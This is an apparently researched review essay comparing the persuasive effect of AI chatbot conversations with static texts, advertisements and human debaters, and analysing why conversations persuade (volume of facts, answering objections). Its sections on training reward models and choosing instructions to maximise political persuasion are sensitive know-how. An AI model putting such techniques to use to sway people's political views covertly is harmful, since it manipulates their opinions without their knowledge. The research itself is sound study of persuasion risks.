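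The timing of surveys also makes chatbots look more persuasive by comparison. Researchers generally ask for people's opinions as soon as a chatbot conversation ends, but in field experiments they often ask days or weeks after the contact, when part of any effect may have faded. The experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck are closer to the chatbot studies in this respect, since participants also answered immediately after a message they had to watch.

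Finding no effect after six weeks or three months is only weak evidence about the effect of ten years of use. Most participants in the Facebook studies had used the platform long before the experiments began, and it may already have changed their opinions as much as it was going to. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that newer users responded differently, which is slight evidence against this, but they also say that their design cannot measure the effects of years of use. They chose to reduce like-minded posts rather than increase them for ethical reasons, and an increase might have had a larger effect.

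These experiments also changed individual participants' feeds while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform changed or closed for a whole country, politicians, news organisations and the participants' friends would adapt too. Experiments that randomise individuals cannot measure the effect of such a nationwide change.

Feeds have many effects that chatbot experiments rarely measure. X's ranking changed which problems people thought most urgent. Reordering hostile posts changed how people felt about their opponents, and leaving Facebook changed how much people knew about the news. A survey that asks only whether someone agrees with a policy would miss much of this. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media and that Americans seldom share it, so feeds probably do not spread mostly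 false beliefs.

### What the comparison can still tell us

Older media have little persuasive effect in the elections that attract the most money. Near the end of a presidential race, mail, canvassing and online advertising all have average effects close to zero, and seeing one extra advertisement in a survey changes voting intentions by less than a percentage point. A chatbot's effect on opinions about basic income or rail fares therefore cannot be assumed to carry over to such a race.

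Ballot measures are a better benchmark for chatbot experiments about policy. Campaign contact moved those votes by about 3 percentage points, while the open conversation about basic income moved support by 21. Part of the gap exists because participants in the experiment had to pay attention and their opinions were measured immediately. Even if a conversation lost most of its effect outside the laboratory, it could still be at least as persuasive per person as a typical campaign contact.

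Feeds can change opinions more than the results from Facebook suggest. The study of X's ranked feed is most comparable to the study of a chatbot that slipped arguments for basic income into everyday conversations. Both lasted about two months and counted everyone assigned to the treatment, including people who saw little of the relevant material. The feed moved opinions by 0.12 SD (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21) and the chatbot by 0.034 SD. The true difference could be small, and the feed's figure combines several topics while the chatbot's covers one. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that a chatbot that hides its arguments is more persuasive than a feed that favours one side.

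Whether a conversation's larger effect justifies its price depends on who is paying. For the price of one conversation, an outside campaign can buy roughly 50 to 75 showings of an advertisement. If each showing moves a different viewer by 0.17 points, the total is 8 to 13 points, compared with about 12 from the conversation. This comparison favours the chatbot because only the advertising estimate is reduced to reflect conditions outside the laboratory. It also compares advertisements about presidential candidates with a conversation about basic income, on which opinions are easier to change. An outside campaign would therefore probably do better with advertisements. A company that already runs a popular chatbot pays only for the computing, so a conversation costs it about as much as one showing of an advertisement. For that company, conversations are much better value if its users are willing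 to have them.

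## Experiments that compare a conversation with a static message or an advertisement

The fairest way to compare a conversation with a static message is to randomly assign people to one or the other on the same subject. Several research teams have run such experiments since 2024, and their results conflict.

### Conversations and short texts

Hackenburg and colleagues found the clearest advantage for conversation. In two of their three experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to a chatbot. GPT-4o wrote the message in one experiment and GPT-4.5 in the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than its message did, and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further than its message did. The three experiments covered 707 British political issues, so the difference is unlikely to come from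 one unusual subject.

GPT-4o's conversations moved people 2.94 points more than its message did, a 41% advantage, so the message must have moved them by about 2.94 ÷ 0.41 = 7.2 points. GPT-4.5's advantage was 52%, which gives about 6.9 points for its message. A text that takes about a minute to read had roughly 70% of the effect of conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over static messages. In May 2024, they recruited 1,862 Americans for an experiment on immigration and 1,819 for one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial view. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had adapted to their age, politics and other characteristics. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4, which made arguments to one group and used the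 style of a motivational interview with the other. The control groups chatted or read about board games.

The researchers had predicted that the generic message would persuade people least, followed by the adapted message, the persuasive conversation and the interview. The results did not follow that order. GPT-4 knew people's characteristics when it talked to them, so the persuasive conversation was both tailored and interactive. But it was not clearly more persuasive than the generic message, which was neither. It was also not clearly better than the generic message at making people willing to vote for a candidate who shared the position GPT-4 had argued for.

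In the schools experiment, however, talking to GPT-4 made people more willing to regard their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, while the messages did not. Argyle and colleagues suspect this happened because GPT-4 often appealed to tolerance when it discussed schools. They found no such effect in the immigration experiment.

### Conversations and campaign videos

In the first of two experiments, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue to some participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers had picked the video for its large effect in earlier research, which made the comparison demanding. The conversation raised support for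 such policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video raised it by 0.349, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was a human or an AI.

In the second experiment, the chatbot (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) again had no advantage over ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms.

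In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) returned to the tuition question in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Conversations raised the share of people who supported lower tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The increases ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. In the earlier study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the teacher's video had each raised support by about 13 points, so chatbots seem to have become more persuasive while the video's effect barely changed.

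The evidence for this lead is weaker than the study's total of 19,145 participants suggests, because the only randomised comparison with an advertisement is the one about tuition. The researchers had planned a second video, which argued against a higher minimum wage, but viewers saw a blank page because of a technical fault. They instead used the estimate from their earlier study, which was 9.7 percentage points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' effect on the same question was 13.6 points. A later experiment tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on another 6,157 people, but it did not include a video.

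Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the chatbots' lead to the greater abilities of the newer models, but the instructions had also changed. In the earlier study, the researchers told Claude to act like a trained canvasser, who listens, acknowledges emotions and builds rapport by showing vulnerability. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this approach worked poorly. In the later study, the models received either a plain request or an instruction to use facts. The newer models also wrote much more, with a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 258 and 281 in the two earlier experiments. Giving a new model the old instructions would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

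Elections provide another, less direct comparison with advertising. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models as canvassers in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed voters' attitudes, but the researchers took their figures for advertising from earlier experiments instead of showing their own participants advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le object that such figures may not apply to different participants and settings. For example, an estimate from American viewers in 2016 is a poor guide to how a Polish voter would respond to a Polish advertisement. The conversations and the advertisements were at least both about candidates.

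### Conversations and more closely matched texts

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, the economist Johannes Walter (2025) tried to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. One group talked to GPT-4o, which had a list of fact-checked arguments. A second group talked to human persuaders, who could use the same list and earned a dollar if they succeeded. A third group only read the list. Each group had about 280 people.

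On average, all three groups moved towards the middle. The readers moved furthest, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People enjoyed the AI conversations more than the alternatives and felt that the chatbot addressed their individual concerns better, but the conversations were not measurably more persuasive. As in the schools experiment, conversation seemed to affect how people saw their opponents. Only those who had talked to the AI became more likely to think that people who disagreed with them shared their moral values.

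Every group in Walter's experiment received some persuasion, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Walter also excluded people who started at the midpoint. Someone who begins at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards, so careless second answers would look like moderation. This problem affects all three groups equally, so it should not distort the comparison between them. A more serious concern is that people may have received different numbers of arguments. Readers saw the whole list, while a chatbot with a few minutes to talk may have used only part of it. If so, the text had an advantage that could have hidden a benefit from interaction.

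A vaccine trial came closer to matching the conversation and the static message in length and time. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The parents either had not vaccinated their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical and other cancers, or were unsure whether their children had been vaccinated. Some parents read government health material of 589 to 680 words, which stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. Others talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. GPT-4o was given each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated the child, but the health material was not tailored to those reasons.

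The text raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 SD compared with no message. GPT-4o raised it by 0.48 SD when it wrote in its usual style, and by 0.33 SD when the researchers limited it to three sentences at a time. Parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the usual version than with the text. About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups never gave a final answer, compared with 13% of those assigned to the text, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

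Sehgal and colleagues contrast their result with that of another American trial, in which a GPT-4 chatbot increased parents' intention to vaccinate more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. Parents in that trial spent much more time with the chatbot than with the brochure. The two trials differed in other ways, but together they suggest that a chatbot's advantage may shrink when readers have to spend as long on the text as others spend with the chatbot.

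Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test, since many psychologists have assumed that people hold them for reasons that evidence doesn't address. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. In one experiment, with 903 people, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in either a three-round conversation or a single message. The conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points out of 100 and the message by 11.8. Belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs.

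After adjusting for people's initial beliefs, the researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The conversation might be much more persuasive than the message, or no more persuasive. More people dropped out of the conversation than the message, which could make the conversation seem more persuasive than it was. When the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded, the effect was 12.5 points for the conversation and 10.3 for the message, a slightly smaller gap.

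GPT-5.2 wrote each single message in this experiment after reading the person's own reasons for believing the theory, so the message could answer those reasons directly, as the first reply in a conversation would. The experiment therefore measures what the later rounds of a conversation add, not how a conversation compares with one text that everyone receives, such as a leaflet. That kind of text might be considerably less persuasive against beliefs as varied as these.

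A smaller experiment in Hebrew also found almost no difference. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked people five yes-or-no questions on topics such as a tax on fatty food. Fifty people then discussed all five with a GPT-4 chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, while another 50 read a paragraph by GPT-4 on each. The chatbot group changed 48 of its 250 answers (19.2%), and the reading group changed 46 of 250 (18.4%). But these totals include changes away from the chatbot's position, and no group answered the questions twice without any discussion or reading in between. Some people would probably have changed a few answers anyway, so the experiment is weak evidence of how persuasive either format was.

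### A pooled estimate that answers a different question

The main attempt so far to combine studies, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), compares AI with human persuaders rather than conversations with static messages. It pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 SD, with a plausible range from 0.05 in favour of humans to 0.09 in favour of AI. This result doesn't show whether conversation is more persuasive, because the difference would still be small if conversation doubled the persuasiveness of both humans and AI.

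Hölbling and colleagues also checked whether AI's persuasive advantage over humans was larger in conversation than in single messages. It was 0.05 SD smaller in single messages, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they also accounted for the subject and the AI model, the difference grew to 0.49 SD and became significant. That would be a very large effect, but the calculation estimates six quantities from only 12 results. The researchers warn that with so little data, a statistical model can fit the quirks of individual studies rather than a general pattern.

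Two of the five results that they classify as conversations come from Chen and colleagues, whose human persuaders appeared in videos, so only the AI could reply. The category therefore mixes two kinds of comparison. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, before researchers had tested most of the newer models.

### The problem of unequal dose

A conversation usually contains more words and facts than a static message, so any advantage may come from the interaction, the extra material or both. The table shows how much the amount of material differed in several of the experiments. The word counts are medians for Chen and colleagues and averages for Sehgal and colleagues, and they include only the chatbot's words.

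| Experiment | Conversation | Static message | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Seven turns in nine minutes, on average | 200 words | Conversation ahead by 2.94 and 3.60 points out of 100 |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), first experiment | 258 words | Three-minute video | No clear difference |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), second experiment | 281 words | Advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds | None in the share of supporters; advertisement ahead by 0.059 points on a five-point scale |
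| Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), tuition | 614 words | Video of 30 to 60 seconds | Conversation ahead by 6.8 percentage points |
| Sehgal and colleagues, usual style | 821 words | 589 to 680 words | Text ahead by 0.05 SD, well within chance |
| Sehgal and colleagues, short replies | 373 words | 589 to 680 words | Text ahead by 0.20 SD, possibly by chance |

Conversation did best when the chatbot supplied far more material than the static message. It had no advantage when the amounts were similar or the static text was longer. This pattern is consistent with the idea that the amount of material matters, but six comparisons on different subjects cannot prove it. The second experiment by Chen and colleagues is a partial exception, because the chatbot supplied about two to four times as many words as the advertisement and still did no better. That estimate assumes that an advertisement of 30 to 60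 seconds has time for perhaps 75 to 150 spoken words. A video also has faces, voices and pictures, which a word count does not include.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how many extra factual claims would explain the advantage of conversation over the short message. Across their different instructions to the models, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 10 to 12 additional claims would account for the whole advantage. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use facts, but fewer than 10 under their other instructions. Extra facts could therefore explain much of the advantage in some conversations, but probably not in all. The estimate assumes that the claims caused the extra persuasion, but instructions that produce more claims may also change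 other things.

Results from conspiracy believers suggest that longer conversations are more persuasive only up to a point. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of factual claims from 26 to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points after the short conversations and 10.9 after the long ones. However, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 or 7 points, so it might not have detected a smaller benefit from longer replies. It's also possible that the first few hundred words matter most, in which case going beyond 200 words could make a conversation much more persuasive, but going beyond 600 would add little.

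This may help explain why Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation. Their participants spent at most a few minutes with GPT-4, so the conversations had less time to present more material than the messages did. The main arguments were similar in both formats, which probably reduced the difference in how much material participants received, but the experiment did not match the number of facts or words.

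The choice of subject may matter too. Argyle and colleagues chose two of the most divisive issues in American politics and argued against each person's existing view. Their single messages moved people by only 2.5 to 4 points, about half as much as the short messages in the British experiments. If opinions on a subject are hard to change by any method, the advantage of a conversation over a text is likely to be smaller and harder to detect.

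Comparing long and short conversations within the same experiment would not solve the problem. Participants in the British experiments could leave after two turns, so they partly chose how long they talked. Those who stayed longer may have been more interested in the subject or more open to persuasion. They might have changed their views more than the others even if the chatbot had said nothing new after the second turn.

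The reason conversation persuades affects which uses of AI to worry about. If it persuades mainly by supplying more facts, a long AI-written article should work about as well on anyone who reads it to the end, and safeguards that apply only to chatbots would not cover it. If interaction has a large effect of its own, chatbots need separate attention even when all the information they give is available elsewhere.

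### How to separate interaction from dose

One solution is to have a model rewrite the chatbot's side of each finished conversation as an essay with the same claims and about the same number of words. A second participant then reads the essay for as long as the first participant spent talking to the chatbot. A third group reads a 200-word message, and a control group gets no persuasion.

Suppose the short message moves people by 7 points, the essay by 9 and the conversation by 10. The extra material then accounts for 2 points and the interaction for 1. Without the essay, researchers would find a 3-point difference between the conversation and the short message but could not tell how much of it came from the interaction.

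An essay is usually better organised than a chat, and a model that rewrites a chat as an essay may drop weak claims or add connections that the chatbot never made. The researchers would need to check that the essay makes the same claims and answers the same objections as the chat. Otherwise they would be comparing two different arguments again.

Giving the second participant the transcript itself avoids any rewriting. Psychologists call this a yoked design, because what happens to one participant determines what the other receives. The two people should start with similar opinions, since a reply to someone who fears that immigration lowers wages may mean little to a person who already favours more immigration. The researchers should also pass on conversations that people abandoned halfway. If they use only the completed ones, the second participants will read only conversations that held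 someone's attention.

A person who reads a transcript of someone else's conversation with a chatbot does not get answers to their own objections and never has to put their views into words. Either difference could explain why a conversation persuades more than a transcript. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask some readers to write a response at each turn before they see the next part of the transcript. These readers would make the same effort as someone in a conversation, but the chatbot would still be replying to somebody else.

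None of the experiments described here used another participant's transcript. Walter came closest to giving everyone the same claims, and Sehgal and colleagues came closest to matching length and time, but neither experiment matched all three.

Such an experiment would also have to be large. Costello and colleagues compared two groups of about 350 people each, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 4.6 points between the conversation and the message. The advantage of conversation in the British experiments was smaller than that. Walter's groups were smaller than Costello's, so the lack of a significant difference between them does not rule out an advantage of the size that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

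If interaction accounted for half of that advantage, the experiment would have to detect a difference of about 1.5 points. The number of people needed rises with the square of the precision required, so each group would have to be about (4.6 ÷ 1.5)² = 9.4 times as large, or roughly 3,300 people if answers vary as much as they did among the conspiracy believers. Four groups would require about 13,000 participants, roughly a sixth of the number Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

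## Why conversations persuade: the volume of facts and the answering of objections

A conversation has room for more facts than a short text, and it lets the persuader find out why someone disagrees and answer that reason. Experiments that compare conversations with texts usually change both advantages at once. Experiments that change what the chatbot does within a conversation give a better idea of how much each advantage matters.

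### Eight ways to instruct a chatbot

In each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each described one technique. Three of these were giving plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories and personal experiences, and pointing to signs that similar people already agreed. The other three were tying the policy to the listener's own values (moral reframing), drawing out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing), and debating with devices used in the British Parliament. The last instruction described all six techniques and let the model choose.

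The request for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. The second-best request beat the basic instruction by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing's failure here is surprising because it has a good record with human canvassers. A chatbot that spends the first few turns getting someone to talk has fewer turns left for arguments, and people may care less about whether a machine listens to them than whether a person does.

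To see whether the facts themselves mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, and the estimate of 0.30 points per claim comes from this relationship. Across all the combinations of model, training and instruction they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

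These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison between instructions, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain, with an estimate of 0.76 and a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99.

### Training a model to choose persuasive replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models to be more persuasive. Training some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made almost no difference. Using a reward model to pick the most promising of a dozen or more draft replies at each turn worked better. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved.

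The reward model added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download, but only about 0.63 points to commercial models such as GPT-4.5. Commercial models may write much the same reply each time, which would leave the reward model little to choose from. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore run a highly persuasive model. But the reward model in this case was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model still depended on a large company's product.

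The companies' own training can affect persuasiveness more than a large increase in computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers predict that using a hundred times as much computing power to train a model would add 3.19 points.

Extra factual claims would explain only a small part of the reward model's gains. The reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add 0.35 points, or 15% of the improvement. Most of the rest must have come from other qualities of the replies, such as better-chosen facts or clearer wording.

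### The contest with champion debaters

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the amount of information varied with the instructions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* first measured how much more persuasive the AI was than expert humans, then limited the amount of information directly.

People in the UK chatted by text about one of ten policy statements with a human or an AI, without knowing which. The researchers told the AI models to use facts and gave the human experts strong incentives to persuade. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, picked the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group of experts had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

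| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points out of 100 | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were longer and contained more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

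The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

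Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered most. Their scores for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points out of 100. Scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell less, by 6 to 7 points, but those drops are still large. The limits also made people wait a minute and a half for each reply. The experiment is therefore good evidence that speed and volume together give AI its lead, but weaker evidence that the number of facts alone does.

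### What a count of claims leaves out

The normal version of the AI made 25 more claims than the slowed-down version, and this came with 4.2 extra points of persuasion, or 0.17 points per claim. That is little more than half the rate in the earlier British experiments, as one would expect if later facts in a conversation add less than earlier ones. The researchers therefore related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, which treats every doubling as adding the same amount. The gain is then 4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12), or about 2.6 points per doubling.

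The debaters don't fit this pattern well. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, from roughly 3 to 4.6. Yet they were about as persuasive as an AI that made 12. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, the AI should have beaten them by about 3.6 points. Either the debaters chose their facts better, or people responded to something in a skilled human's messages other than the number of facts.

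The number of claims nevertheless accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect across the 13 groups of humans and AI models in the first two experiments, and it predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A long list of claims may make a case look strong, even to someone who doesn't examine it. Or a persuader who makes many claims may be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener, even without knowing the listener's objection.

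### How a reply answers an objection

Suppose a council plans a bus lane on a high street and a shopkeeper rates the plan 20 out of 100. A leaflet might give her nine good facts about journey times and air quality, but a chatbot can ask what bothers her most. She replies that vans will no longer be able to stop and unload. The chatbot answers that the lane operates only from 7 to 10 in the morning, and asks when her deliveries come. She says they come at noon, but that most of her customers drive. The chatbot then cites a survey in which four in five shoppers on the street had arrived on foot or by bus, and she raises her rating to 45.

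The chatbot first got her to state a reason. It found a fact relevant to that reason and asked about her delivery times to connect the fact to her own case. Her next answer showed that she was less worried about vans but had another, underlying worry, so the chatbot moved on to her customers. It gave her two facts instead of nine, but both were relevant to her shop.

Answering objections only works if people know and admit their real reasons. If the shopkeeper dislikes the council and mentions vans because that sounds more reasonable, even a perfect answer about vans won't change her mind. There also has to be a good answer. If the lane did run all day, the chatbot would have to mislead her or change the subject.

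A persuader who doesn't know the listener's objection can present more facts instead. If each fact had a one in ten chance of addressing what matters most to a particular listener, the chance that at least one of n facts did so would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 41% for 5 facts, 72% for 12 and 98% for 37, so tripling the facts from 12 to 37 raises the chance by only about a third. A persuader who knows the objection may need only one fact.

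### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a good subject for studying objections because believers often have detailed reasons that a general rebuttal doesn't mention. Two people who believe the same theory may also rely on different evidence, so a leaflet that rebuts the best-known claim could fail to address many readers' reasons.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) designed their experiments around this problem. Americans described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and each person rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The model then received the theory, the evidence and the rating, with instructions to change the person's mind. Its first message could therefore address, for example, a video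 or document the person had mentioned. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, people rated the sentence again. The control group talked to the AI about something else, such as firefighters.

In one experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27.4% of those who had argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the other experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group.

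In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of these conversations at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Usual version | 10.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| People know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
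| The AI may not use evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under that ban, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies and feelings, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Its specific factual claims fell from about 13 per conversation to fewer than one. When the AI tried only to inform, it did much less to build rapport but persuaded just as well, so rapport seems to have contributed little.

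An AI banned from using evidence or counterarguments can't supply many facts or rebut the reasons a person has just given, so the ban doesn't show which of the two matters more.

The same experiment can't settle whether the number of claims still matters once a chatbot knows someone's reasons. Its shorter conversations had 18 claims instead of 26 and no smaller effect, which may mean, as Costello and colleagues suggest, that well-aimed facts matter more than quantity. But if doubling the number of claims adds 2.6 points, as in the contest with the debaters, the drop from 26 to 18 should reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, far less than the experiment could reliably detect.

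The belief that a machine is impartial or unusually well informed seems to be only a minor reason people change their minds. According to *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations also worked when people believed they were talking to a human. In three pooled experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the beliefs of those with low trust still shifted by 10.7 points.

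### Changing minds with few facts

An AI can sometimes weaken a belief even when it has little evidence to present. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran an experiment in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Some people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI, and others read a list of the facts known at the time. The conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list did. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the difference was 6.5 points.

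The lists themselves had little effect. Subtracting these differences from the conversations' lead over an unrelated chat leaves about 1.4 points for the Trump list and 1.0 for the Kirk list. In the conversations about Trump, the AI used less evidence and argument than it had against older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, pointed people to reliable sources, and asked questions such as what evidence would count against their suspicions.

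Questions alone may be enough for some people. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that got believers to reflect on what was uncertain in their theories. Afterwards, they held those theories less firmly. This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where an AI did poorly without evidence, but that AI also had to do without reasoning, and asking people how they know something is a form of reasoning.

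The experiment on the assassinations is good evidence that a conversation can do more than deliver the known facts. It doesn't show that answering objections made the difference, because people also spent more time with the AI than with the list, and the AI could make arguments that weren't on it.

### Separating relevance from quantity

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (Velez, Liu and Clifford, 2025) is the closest researchers have come to isolating the effect of answering objections, though it didn't use conversation to persuade people. An AI model asked people about a political attitude they held strongly and identified a belief they described as central to it. Some people then read a factual argument against that belief. Others read a factual argument against a different belief that was relevant to the attitude but that they hadn't mentioned. A third group read something unrelated.

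For the shopkeeper, this would mean a single message containing a fact about either deliveries or air quality. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, but the argument against the central belief changed the underlying attitude more and for longer. Since both groups received factual arguments, the advantage probably came from relevance rather than extra information. This may help explain why fact-checks often correct a belief without changing a political opinion that rests on something else.

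The result supports the first step in handling an objection, which is to address the person's stated reason. It is not evidence about the second step, in which the persuader hears the reply and adjusts. None of the trials described here separated the effect of adjusting from the effect of the information it adds. The extra rounds in *Just the Facts* added new answers and new facts together, and *AI out-persuades expert humans* varied how much the AI could write but not whether it answered the person.

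Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models participants' written explanations of their views in advance, and such personalisation never added more than a point to the persuasive effect. This is weaker evidence against targeting than it looks, because people in the other group could explain their views once the conversation began, so the model soon had similar information about both groups.

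A proper test would keep the number and quality of facts the same and vary only whether they address the person's objection. One chatbot would answer the objection. The other would acknowledge it politely and then give an equally strong fact about something else. People might find this evasive and trust the second chatbot less, which would exaggerate the benefit of answering objections. The researchers would need to measure trust as well as opinions. They would also need to check that the second chatbot had not answered the objection, since chatbots tend to do so even when told not to.

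### When asking for facts does not help

Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the British experiments' instruction to use facts. Overall, this worked no better than simply asking the models to persuade. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, averaged across immigration and the minimum wage.

| Model | Plain request | Instruction to use facts |
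|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction to use facts made both GPT models less persuasive. The drop for GPT-4.1 is too large to attribute to chance, while the drop for GPT-5 is even larger but less precisely estimated. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error. A company that tested only GPT-5 would conclude that asking for facts makes a chatbot much less dangerous, whereas one that tested only the models in the British experiments would conclude that it makes a chatbot more dangerous.

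Newer models may already use so many facts that asking for more adds little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model with a persuasion instruction and 60 political positions from the British experiments. The model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the original experiments. This could explain why the instruction no longer helps, but not why it would do harm.

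Chen, Kalla and Le looked for an explanation in 4,790 conversations, which an AI model rated for ten persuasive strategies. The use of named sources and numbers had no association with how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as telling someone to call their state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them most under the plain request. Rebutting the person had a clear negative association, which seems to count against the idea that conversations persuade by answering objections.

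As the researchers acknowledge, cause and effect may be reversed in these associations. A chatbot may suggest signing a petition because someone has already been persuaded, or offer more rebuttals because someone keeps resisting. The ratings for sources and numbers also measure something narrower than the number of claims. For example, "The lane closes at ten" is a checkable fact with no source, but it may be the one the shopkeeper needed.

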